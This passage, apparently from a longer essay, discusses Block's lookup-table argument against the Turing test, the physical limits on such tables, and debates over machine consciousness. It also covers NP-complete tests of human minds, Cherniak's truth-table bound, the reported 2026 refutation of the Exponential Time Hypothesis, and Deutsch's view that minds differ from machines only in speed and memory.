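A language model computes each token with a new pass through its layers. A machine could skip those passes if someone had already worked out and stored a reply to everything a person might say. In 1981 Block described such a machine to argue that sensible conversation does not prove intelligence.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. On a common reading of the test, intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a judge types. Block challenged this reading by trying to describe something that has this capacity but no intelligence.

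### How the machine works

A person can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is huge but finite. Block imagines a team that lists them all and keeps the ones in which the second speaker's remarks make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far and types the fourth line of one of them. This continues until the hour is over. In a version that stores less, the conversations form a tree. Each remark the judge could make leads to a single stored reply, and the tree branches again from there.

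Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of it. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies without understanding anything, but the person at the other end has to hear the question, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge asked anything.

Block also describes Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. So people already accept that good performance can be misleading. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

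### Conceivable or buildable?

For this argument, Block's machine only has to be conceivable. If intelligence just means the capacity for sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. A coherent description of such a machine therefore refutes the definition, even if the machine is physically impossible.

Whether anyone could build the machine affects what a judge may conclude about a real machine that has just passed the test. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber granted Block the conceptual point and took up this practical question in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had apparently sketched the same kind of machine in 1956.

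### Counting the entries

Block himself raised the problem of the machine's size. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in the hour. That gives 10^1,500 conversations.

Shieber's figures for speech give a far larger table. At 200 words a minute and about five bits of information per word, a speaker produces 60,000 bits in an hour. Each bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table needs about 2^60,000 entries, or 10^18,062. This estimate is higher than Block's because an hour at 200 words a minute contains 600 sentences of 20 words, six times Block's number, and because five bits per word allows 10³⁰ versions of each sentence, where Block allowed 10¹⁵.

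McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reached a similar number in a different way. He let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly words from a dictionary of 10,000, and counted about 10^367 possible messages. For an hour of roughly 50 exchanges, he estimated that the tree would have 10^17,500 nodes, although (10^367)^50 is 10^18,350.

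The 2^60,000 figure assumes that the judge talks for the whole hour. If the judge talks for half of it, the table needs 2^30,000 entries, which is still far too many to store. The figure is also too low in one respect, because it counts only likely English and a judge can type anything. A judge can type 95 characters on a keyboard, including the space. At one bit per atom, the reference device has room for an entry for every message only up to 12 characters, the length of "How are you?"

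### How many seconds fit

Each extra second of talk multiplies the table by about 100,000, whereas each extra row multiplies the Rule 110 table by a little more than eight. Even an enormous increase in storage therefore adds only a few seconds of conversation. The times below assume that each entry takes one bit, less than any real reply would need. The last four rows come from the calculations that accompany *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014).

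| Storage | Bits | Talk covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reference device, one bit per atom | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 seconds |
| Reference device, Lloyd's maximum memory | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 6 seconds |
| Reference device, one bit per Planck volume | 3 × 10^101 | 20 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5.6 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 7 × 10^115 | 23 seconds |
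| The universe, one bit per Planck volume | 5 × 10^183 | 37 seconds |
| The same, but only storage that signals can reach in time | 10^136 | 27 seconds |

A Planck volume is a cube one Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) on each side. Shieber chose the figure of one bit per Planck volume because it grossly overestimates what any material could hold.

He took the universe to be a sphere about seven billion light years in radius. A table filling that sphere could cover 36.6 seconds of talk, but almost all of it would be too far away to use, because in that time light can reach the machine only from storage within 36.6 light-seconds. A table filling that smaller region covers about 27.2 seconds, which shrinks the reachable region again. Repeating the calculation gives a limit of 27.1 seconds. The limit is 26.9 seconds if a signal has to travel out to the stored reply and back, and 25.7 seconds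 if it has to make a hundred round trips.

Shieber's supplement appears to mistakenly use 1.616 × 10³⁵ Planck lengths per metre instead of 6.19 × 10³⁴. This makes the storage about 18 times too large. Since 18 is a little more than 2⁴, the extra storage allows about four more bits of conversation, which makes his times about a quarter of a second too long.

Looking up stored answers would take far fewer sequential steps than computing them. To find an entry among 2^60,000, the machine needs one two-way choice for each bit of conversation, so 60,000 choices in the hour would be enough. A language model that spoke 12,000 words would write about 16,000 tokens and, at Erdil's 200 matrix multiplications per token, run about three million matrix multiplications in sequence. Block's machine would have time to spare, so it would have to delay its replies to seem human. McDermott points out that Aunt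 Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each entry also has to record how long to pause.

### What the size limit refutes

Block also suggested that a version of his machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, creatures as small as electrons might record the tapes, which might fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replied that however finely matter divides, gravity limits the information in a region by its surface area. He puts the limit for the universe at about 10^120 bits, enough for 24 seconds of conversation at the rate he assumes. This limit is unproven, but even 10^1,200 bits would cover only about four minutes.

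Block also proposed making the table smaller by holding the test in Basic English, which has 850 words, and by having the machine imitate a bored or rambling person instead of a perfect conversationalist. Even if such restrictions cut the information in each word from five bits to two, an hour of 12,000 words would still need 2^24,000 entries. Block admitted that tricks only postpone the explosion. He thought they might postpone it long enough to imitate human conversation, but by Shieber's numbers they can't if the machine remains a complete table.

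A machine could save much more storage by computing some of its replies. McDermott's example is a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that". A complete table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name, while a program that keeps the name in memory needs only one copy. Block suggested a hybrid of this kind, combining some stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. McDermott objects that nobody has a short list of tricks that would be enough. Making the table small enough would mean solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence, and the resulting machine would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

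A judge might still worry that a machine passed because its makers had guessed the questions. One recorded hour takes only 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, so a table could hold a vast number of conversations while covering almost none of the possible ones. Shieber addresses this worry with random sampling. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles more than three-quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones is below 1 in 500. For 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷. A table that covered only a tiny fraction would be far less likely to pass. This evidence should convince only the judge who picks the questions, because an audience can't tell whether the judge and the programmer agreed on them beforehand.

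Block had anticipated a change to the definition that would require a machine to avoid exponential growth. He replied that such a condition concerns the machine's internal processing, so anyone who adds it has already accepted his view. Shieber answers that a judge can check the condition from outside, because a machine that keeps passing random tests of a minute or more cannot be using a complete table, which would not fit in the universe. The two have little left to disagree about, since a long conversation can rule out Block's machine even though intelligence and sensible replies are, as Block says, different concepts.

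Shieber concluded in 2014 that the memorising-machine objection to the Turing test is invalid, which is correct if the test is meant to provide evidence about real machines. McDermott reports a similar defence by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing never defined thinking and needed his claim to hold only in the actual world. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber put the limit at a few seconds at most, which fits the one-mile-radius sphere with realistic storage better than his 27-second bound does.

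The size limit applies only to complete tables. Shieber says he has not proved the Turing test sufficient, since some other objection might succeed. Block himself described a computer that predicts what someone would say by simulating every particle in their body, or their neurons, or their psychology. Such a machine could run for a year on the same equipment as for an hour, so it doesn't have to grow with the length of the conversation as the table does. Block thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too, though according to Shieber he later said this went too far. A language model is also small enough to build, so the size of Block's table doesn't settle whether the model is intelligent.

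### Is the table really unintelligent?

McDermott accepts for the sake of argument that the table exists, but denies that it is obviously unintelligent. He starts with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether the program has conscious experience. Much of cognitive science assumes that such a program is possible, and if any program can think, this one does.

McDermott then rewrites the program as an optimising compiler might. A compiler turns a program into machine instructions, sometimes producing more of them so that the program runs faster. McDermott replaces the instruction "read the judge's remark and work out a reply" with a list of every possible remark and a reply already worked out for each. He does the same for every remark that could follow each of those, until the list covers the whole hour of conversation. The result is equivalent to Block's table.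 The program gives the same replies at every stage, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it stopped being intelligent.

The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence, because small steps can add up to a large difference. Removing sand one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap, even though there is no clear point at which it stops being one. A bigger difficulty is that working out a reply in advance means running the model of Aunt Bertha on that remark. If the model thinks, it does so while the table is being built. McDermott himself disqualifies a table filled in by actors, because the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. The same reasoning seems to apply to his own table, which records the model's thinking. His rewriting moves the long chains of steps from the hour of the test to the time before it.

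His stronger point is that any computer running for an hour passes through a finite number of states, so its possible conversations can be drawn as a tree like Block's, however it works. A machine needs only about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, to keep track of its place in a tree of 10^17,500 nodes. The machinery that moves it from one node to the next takes up the space. A table needs a separate entry for every move, whereas an intelligent program might need only a compact set of rules. A machine whose possible conversations form a huge tree therefore isn't necessarily just looking up replies.

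### Lookup tables and machine consciousness

The size of lookup tables is also at issue in a dispute about consciousness. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses lookup tables to argue that current language models are not conscious.

Hoel begins with how to test a theory of consciousness. The theory predicts from a system's inner workings whether it is conscious, and observers judge the same thing from its behaviour. He then considers replacing the system with one that behaves identically but works differently. The observers' judgment stays the same, so if the theory's prediction changes, the two conflict and Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction depends only on behaviour, it can never conflict with the observers' judgment. No experiment could then refute the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

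A lookup table contains only inputs and outputs, so only a trivial theory could call it conscious. Hoel connects the table to a language model through a neural network with a single hidden layer, which can approximate the model's replies to any desired accuracy. If a theory calls the language model conscious because of some internal feature, such as its many layers, that feature disappears somewhere between the model and the table while the replies stay the same. Hoel concludes that any theory that calls the language model conscious is either false or trivial.

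He thinks people may escape the argument because they learn continually, so a fixed table can't stand in for them. He doesn't count a language model's use of the earlier conversation as learning, because the model's weights stay the same and it receives the whole text again as input.

Julian D'Costa (2026), in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody could build the table. He contrasts it with a single-digit multiplication chip, which can either store all 100 products, using about 3,000 transistors, or compute them with about 1,500. Anyone can build both versions and compare them. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that reads up to 2,048 tokens, takes about 40 gigabytes to store, but a table of its outputs for every possible input would take about 10^9,641 bytes. D'Costa argues that observers can draw conclusions only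 from behaviour they can observe, so the comparison Hoel needs can never take place.

Hoel answered that his argument does not require anyone to build the substitutes. He said that if physicists could describe a machine that would disprove general relativity but was too big to build, they should still start to doubt the theory. He added that the table is only the extreme case. The single-layer network and the shortest program that gives the same replies would also work as substitutes.

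Hoel is right that a theory can fail in a case nobody can build, and we know what the table would reply because it is by definition a copy of the model. But his answer weakens the first reason he gives elsewhere in the paper for thinking that the argument applies more strongly to language models than to people, which is that substitutes for the models are "constructible". If it doesn't matter whether a substitute can be built, Block's table of Aunt Bertha's replies seems to count as a substitute for a person.

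The other substitutes don't clearly help either. Hoel's widest single-layer network has one hidden unit for every possible input, so it is as impossible to build as the table, and the approximation theorem doesn't guarantee that a much smaller one would work. The shortest program does fit, since it can't be longer than the program for the language model. But nobody knows how to find it, and it might work in much the same way as the model. D'Costa's title also overstates his result. At most, his argument shows that whatever produces such conversation in our universe must have some internal structure, which is not the same as being conscious.

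A more basic weakness in Hoel's argument is the rule that a theory is false if it implies different conclusions about two systems that behave alike. Observers can change their minds when they learn how a system works, as they do about Jones and his chess. Someone who learns that a machine is reading from a list will stop treating its remarks as evidence of experience. A theory on which the language model is conscious and the table is not would then match the observers' judgments in both cases.

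Block's tree also causes trouble for the exemption that Hoel gives to people. Hoel calls a system static if the same input always gets the same output, apart from chance or changes that the input didn't cause. By that definition, the tree machine isn't static, because it moves to a new place in the tree after every remark. A judge who asks "What's my name?" before and after introducing himself as Pradeep gets two different replies. The machine's place in the tree is stored inside it and changes with every remark, much like the internal memory that Hoel accepts as a sign of learning. He might instead treat it as a record of the conversation, like the text that a language model rereads. But if the tree machine counts as a learner, it could stand in for a person for an hour, and Hoel's argument against language models would apply to people too.

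## A proposed test of whether minds exceed machines

Block's conversation table is far too large to build, but it is finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in principle. Aaronson concluded in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that anyone who thinks no computer could match a person's behaviour would need to show that every such program takes too much time or memory for a physical computer.

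Some writers hope to show by experiment that minds exceed machines. They argue that if a person solved a problem too large for any physical computer, the mind could not be a machine. Aaronson calls such proposals "sword-in-the-stone" tests, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The most famous comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that a computer following fixed rules can never establish that those rules are consistent, while human mathematicians simply see that they are. Critics replied that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before, and that Gödel's theorem, which the argument relies on, doesn't apply to a computer that makes occasional mistakes as people do.

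### The NP-complete version

In *What's Hard for Computers Is Easy for Humans* (Mind Matters, 2020), the engineer Eric Holloway proposed using hard puzzles to test whether minds exceed machines. A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of the input length. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

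The NP-complete problem 3-SAT is like choosing a guest list under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away", each naming at most three people. Checking a list takes one pass through the conditions, but finding one that satisfies them all can be hard. With 266 people there are 2²⁶⁶ possible lists, or about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of particles in the observable universe. Holloway also uses 266 yes-or-no choices to show how quickly such problems outgrow any computer.

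Holloway's test starts with an NP-complete problem that people routinely solve with ease. The experimenter creates a puzzle of this type so large that a computer the size of the universe could not solve it in the universe's lifetime, and gives it to a person. If the person succeeds, Holloway sees three possible explanations: the puzzle may belong to a group that happens to be easy, the mind may have an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems, or the mind may not be physical. He would rule out an easy group by choosing puzzles at random and running many trials. He admits that an efficient algorithm is harder to rule out. If nobody finds a problem of this kind, he says, we can safely conclude that the mind is probably reducible to a computer program.

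The proposal's one real merit is that anyone can check the person's answer. But the number of possible answers is a poor guide to difficulty. A list of 266 names has about 10⁵³¹ possible orders, yet a computer can alphabetize it with fewer than 2,000 comparisons. Ordinary programs usually solve 3-SAT puzzles with 266 variables within seconds, even ones chosen to be hard.

Choosing puzzles at random doesn't remove the easy ones either, because the sample is only as hard as the pool it comes from. A random 3-SAT puzzle with few conditions per variable almost always has a solution that is easy to find, and in one with a great many conditions, a search soon reaches a contradiction. The hardest have about 4.3 conditions per variable. A random sample from an easy pool will be easy too, and a pool of problems that people already find easy is likely to contain easy puzzles.

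Sudoku shows another difficulty. In Communications of the ACM's *The Limits of Computability*, the mathematician Avi Wigderson calls it his favourite new example of an NP-complete problem. He means Sudoku on grids of any size, such as 16 × 16 or 25 × 25. Newspaper puzzles have a fixed size, so solving one doesn't show how a person's solving time grows with the size of the grid.

Holloway also lists chess and Go as NP-complete. The usual versions of both games for boards of any size are probably harder than that, since nobody knows a quick way to check that a move leads to a forced win. Beating an opponent is much easier than solving the game. Computers have beaten the best human players at both games, but Holloway says that computers are vastly inferior "on an equal playing field" and suggests that people might always win on a slightly larger board. He gives no measurements for either claim.

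Even a clear success would be weak evidence that minds exceed machines. If the mind had an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems, a computer could presumably run it too, so we would have discovered a remarkable program. Failure wouldn't show that the mind is a program, because a non-physical mind might also be unable to solve such problems efficiently.

### Aaronson on human problem solving

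Aaronson agrees that if people could solve arbitrary NP-complete problems in polynomial time, that would be excellent evidence that no computer can efficiently simulate them. But he sees no reason to think they can, and excellent reasons to think they can't. Factoring is in NP, so anyone who could solve NP-complete problems quickly should be able to factor enormous numbers. Factoring is hard for both people and ordinary computers, but computers are better at it.

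He even doubts that people can efficiently solve every problem in P. A person could check whether a number is prime by working through the known method on paper. But if the test allows paper, it is unclear why it should forbid a computer.

Aaronson says that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they usually mean that it seems at least as hard for people as for computers. If people have abilities that computers can't simulate efficiently, those abilities probably involve something other than solving such problems. He describes two hypothetical examples.

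People might be uniquely good at tasks like painting or writing poetry, and these tasks may have no efficient reduction to or from NP-complete problems. In that case, no efficient program could even tell great poetry from bad. If one could, writing a great poem would be a problem in NP, and so would reduce efficiently to any NP-complete problem.

The other possibility is that people are faster on special cases that have a pattern. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. A person sees this at once. Written as a logic puzzle, it has about a million yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. The logic programs of the time would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Researchers have proved that large classes of such programs can't avoid taking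 that many steps.

But the proof covers only those classes. In 1976 the computer scientist Stephen Cook had already found a short proof of the pigeonhole principle, using a logical system that can introduce new variables. A program that can count also solves the puzzle easily. Aaronson concludes that anyone who builds a test on "higher-level patterns" must explain what these are and why no efficient program could detect them.

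His other examples of problems where people might do better than machines were proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms. These are now weaker candidates for a test, since AI models did both kinds of work in 2026.

### Timing people on larger and larger problems

Holloway's proposal includes no data on how people's solving times grow as problems get larger. Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and Walther (2023) measured this for two tasks, neither believed to be NP-complete, in *Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures*. In the main experiment, 94 people searched for a small smiley face hidden in a square of random black and white dots. The face was always 7 dots wide and the right way up, and the square ranged from 20 to 565 dots on a side. Most people did 150 to 200 searches. To remove the time spent moving and clicking, the team also timed people on squares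 where the face had a different colour and stood out immediately.

A machine that checks one position at a time needs about n² steps for a square n dots wide. The team compared the results with curves for n² steps, n steps and a single step, at 100 milliseconds per step. Every search was faster than the n² curve, and the six fastest people mostly stayed below the n curve. The ten slowest came closer to the n² curve. The same person's times also varied widely on squares of similar size. Participants said they sometimes saw the face at once and sometimes had to scan the whole picture.

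Beating the n² curve means little at large sizes, because the curve allows almost nine hours for the largest square, longer than anyone would search for a smiley face. The n curve allows 57 seconds, so it is a more useful comparison.

The team roughly reproduced the results with a simulated network that checks a window about 20 dots wide all at once and then moves on, with some random errors added. The largest square contains about 800 such windows, which take 80 seconds at 100 milliseconds each. The fastest people's times also grew about as slowly as those of a quantum search algorithm would. But the simulated network is an ordinary parallel one, so the results give no reason to suppose the brain uses quantum computing.

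For the second task, the team asked four expert mental calculators, recruited through the Mental Calculation World Cup, to factor numbers of up to seven digits into two primes without notes. Their methods included running through memorised primes, looking for nearby perfect squares and, in one description, "just looking at a number and waiting for anything to spring to mind". Solving times showed no clear relation to the size of the number. They seemed to depend somewhat on the size of the smaller factor, but four people are too few to be sure.

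Neither task suggests that people can do what computers can't. A processor can compare the face with every position in the largest square in a few milliseconds, which takes about 15 million dot comparisons. A seven-digit number that isn't prime has a prime factor among the first 446 primes, and a computer can try them all in microseconds. No set of timings at limited sizes can show how the times would grow for ever-larger problems, which is what complexity classes describe. The method may still be useful for studying the brain without assuming how it works, as Van Valkenhoef and colleagues propose.

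### Cherniak's 138 propositions

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), used the size of a problem to draw almost the opposite conclusion from Holloway's. His calculation, which is also in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), is about a limit that people and machines share. He was criticising theories of rationality that require all of a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another.

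A *truth table* is one way to check whether beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone believes that if the train is late Ann will miss dinner, that the train is late, and that Ann will not miss dinner. These beliefs involve two propositions, "the train is late" and "Ann misses dinner". Each can be true or false, so the table has four lines. No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. Each additional proposition doubles the number of lines, so n propositions need 2ⁿ lines.

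Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ lines per second. He let it run for 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe:

2 × 10¹⁰ years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 2.9 × 10²³ lines per second ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴¹ lines

The computer could barely finish a truth table for 137 propositions, which has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, but not one for 138, which has 3.5 × 10⁴¹. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, as now estimated, the computer could not finish even the table for 137.

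Cherniak's figure of 138 refers to logically independent propositions, the simple statements from which beliefs are built, though people often retell it as a limit of 138 beliefs. If 138 beliefs were themselves independent, any combination of them could be true, so they would automatically be consistent and nobody would need a truth table to check them.

He estimated that a human mind holds about three million items, including words, facts, memories and skills. Even an ideally fast computer couldn't check a belief system of that size by truth table, so it makes no sense to demand that a person do so. He concluded that a program for the whole mind would have to be "quick-and-dirty", using methods that are fast enough to be useful but sometimes give wrong answers.

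We can redo the calculation for the reference device. A single chain of femtosecond steps, the ceiling for ordinary matter, has 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps in an hour. If each step checks one line, the chain can finish a table for 61 propositions. If all 3 × 10²⁵ atoms of a silicon device each check a line every femtosecond, they can finish one for 146. The table below gives each checker one hour and one line per operation:

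| Checker | Lines in an hour | Largest complete table |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 10 mental steps a second | 3.6 × 10⁴ | 15 propositions |
| Processor core at 6 gigahertz | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 44 |
| One chain of femtosecond steps | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 61 |
| Brain's total work, 10¹⁶ operations a second | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |
| Device with 1 kilowatt of cooling, erasing one bit per line | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 90 |
| Every atom of a silicon device | 1.1 × 10⁴⁴ | 146 |
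| Lloyd's limit on total work | 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ | 180 |

All these figures are generous, since no atom can check a line by itself. But if checking a line took a thousand atoms instead of one, the figure of 146 would fall only to 136, because checking a thousand times fewer lines means handling only about ten fewer propositions.

In one hour, the device's atoms can finish a larger truth table than Cherniak's computer can in 20 billion years. Each atom is about 300 million times slower than his computer, but the atoms all work at once. The lines of a truth table don't depend on one another, so processors can split them up as easily as the separate sums in the clerks' example. A machine with one processor per line could check 138 propositions in a few layers of gates and combine the results in 138 more layers. A truth table therefore tests how much total work a device can do and hardly tests its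 sequential speed.

### When a bound assumes a method

Cherniak's figure applies to truth tables, but there are faster ways to check some sets of beliefs for consistency. If each belief mentions at most two propositions, as in "if the train is late, Ann will miss dinner", a program can follow the implications from one proposition to the next and look for a contradiction. For 138 propositions this takes tens of thousands of steps at most.

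If each belief mentions three propositions, the problem is 3-SAT, and no known method solves it that quickly. The best proven methods before October 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n propositions, ignoring smaller factors. For 138 propositions this is about 10¹⁶ steps, which a single chain of femtosecond steps could do in ten seconds. Practical programs are usually much faster. They make guesses until they reach a contradiction, then work out which guesses caused it. They then add a condition that rules out every other arrangement with the same mistake, which can eliminate a huge number of lines of the truth table at once.

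Until 2026, many researchers assumed that all algorithms for 3-SAT shared a similar limit. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes it as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. This is too strong, since the hypothesis allowed algorithms that take 1.307ⁿ steps, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible answers. It ruled out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

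OpenAI's refutation of 26 October 2026 was an algorithm of exactly this kind, and Anthropic announced its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The factor that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still about 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

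The refutation removed an assumption but did not make any real puzzle easier to solve. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. For puzzles with as many conditions as variables, his improvements lowered the figure from 2³³'⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰. The universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ particles, so nobody could write down a puzzle that large. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. He also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could win below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, though a new kind of method outside that class could still do better.

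The refutation doesn't extend to every NP-complete problem. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation also doesn't disprove a weaker conjecture from 1990, which rules out methods with an exponent such as n^0.99. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend this conjecture in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* and prove that many results that relied on the old hypothesis still hold under it, with a slightly smaller exponent.

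Other assumptions of this kind proved false in the same month. In about n² steps, a program can check whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. Researchers widely believed that the exponent could not go below 2, until Anthropic found a method with an exponent of 1.9992. Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published the reasons he had written down two years earlier for believing three such conjectures, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, though he had admitted that this was not mathematical evidence. Ryan Williams, who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated.

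Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, had found a similar gap in a published paper that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. The paper argued that SAT, which is 3-SAT without a limit on the length of conditions, essentially requires trying every answer. Allender and Williams objected that it made an unjustified assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. The October algorithms don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is true, because they work only when conditions have a fixed maximum length.

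Holloway's test needs a lower bound that holds for every method a computer could use, and nobody has proved one for any NP-complete problem. Without it, a person who beat the best known program would show only that the program could be improved.

### A cleaner test, as an illustration

A test based on sequential steps would avoid some of these problems. The version here is an illustration, not a published proposal. The tester sets a new time-lock puzzle with a chain of 10²⁰ successive squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number. The tester knows the number's secret prime factors and can use them to check a reply almost at once. A solver who has to run the whole chain would need about 28 hours, even at one squaring per femtosecond.

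The main advantage over 3-SAT is that extra hardware barely helps. A tester using 3-SAT has to rule out every computer, however large, that could divide up the search, while here the limit depends on how fast one chain of steps can run. The tester can also set the exact length of the chain. Almost all puzzles made from large random primes are equally hard, and nobody could plausibly guess a 617-digit answer.

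If a person gave the right answer within the hour, the tester would still have to consider explanations other than a non-physical mind. The person might have stolen the primes, found a fast way to factor, or discovered a shortcut through the chain, which nobody has proved impossible. A computer could use any of these methods too. Asking the person to factor the number would help to tell these explanations apart, since someone who used the primes to get the answer could name the primes.

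Such a result is unlikely. Squaring one 617-digit number by the school method takes about 190,000 single-digit multiplications, even if none is repeated. At ten multiplications a second, a person calculating mentally would need more than five hours for these alone, before adding up the products or finding the remainder, and the full calculation requires 10²⁰ squarings.

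## The dispute over whether speed is a difference in kind

A person who fails the squaring test could do each step, and could finish the whole chain with pencil, paper and enough years. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a fast machine therefore differs from a person only in degree.

A smaller computation makes the disagreement concrete. A processor core takes about 2 × 10¹³ sequential steps in an hour. Someone who followed the same program by hand, at one step a second and without sleeping, would need

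2 × 10¹³ seconds ÷ 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 630,000 years

At one step a second, a person would need about twice as long as our species has existed to complete the steps the core does in an hour. Helpers wouldn't shorten that time, because the steps are sequential. One step a second is also generous, since a typical step might add two 19-digit numbers. In an hour the person would complete 3,600 steps, which the core does in about 0.65 microseconds.

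### Deutsch: only speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people can understand anything that can be understood. In the episode *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects AI systems to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch replied that brains can run any program if they have enough time and storage, so "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity". He argued that both can be increased, and that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

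Deutsch then considers the idea that people might be unable to understand some concepts. The astronomer Martin Rees believes that aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that people never could, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers that if this took a special piece of brain that people lack, that piece could only be a computer of some kind, exchanging electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that worked out the right signals could do the same job, so anyone could have one fitted.

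Deutsch accepts that time limits us, and says we couldn't solve many travelling salesman problems in the age of the universe. But he separates computing something from understanding it. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, we would lose some predictions but could still work out the function's properties. Time-lock puzzles illustrate his point. A student can learn in an afternoon why the puzzle's maker has a shortcut, without doing any of the 80 trillion squarings.

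The 630,000 years therefore don't refute him. A truth with no short explanation would be a harder case. At one step a second, a person could follow at most 2.5 billion dependent steps in an 80-year life. A processor core runs that many cycles in under half a second. Some true statements must have only very long proofs, because there are infinitely many truths and only finitely many short proofs, but nobody knows whether any of those statements matter to us.

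Critics reply that a universal computer, in the strict sense, has unlimited memory, and no brain does. Limited memory means some theories can't fit in a brain at all, which the critics consider a limit in kind. They add that a person could follow a program's rules for years without grasping what the result meant. Deutsch himself distinguishes understanding from computing, and if understanding is more than computing, a brain's ability to compute anything doesn't show that it can understand everything.

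Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory as easily as Deutsch assumes. Amdahl's law gives some support to this doubt. Suppose half the time in a chain of thought is spent on steps in an implanted chip and half on steps in ordinary neurons. However fast the chip becomes, the whole chain runs at most twice as fast. To think a thousand times faster, a person would have to move the steps that took at least 99.9% of the original running time out of the neurons, leaving little of the old brain involved.

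Patel also pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that because so many people are affected, the cause must be software, meaning culture and what people want to learn, rather than hardware. Patel cited studies of identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores are very similar. Deutsch answered that some unknown factor might explain the similarity. That is possible, but an unidentified factor gives little reason to prefer his account.

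### LeCun and Hassabis

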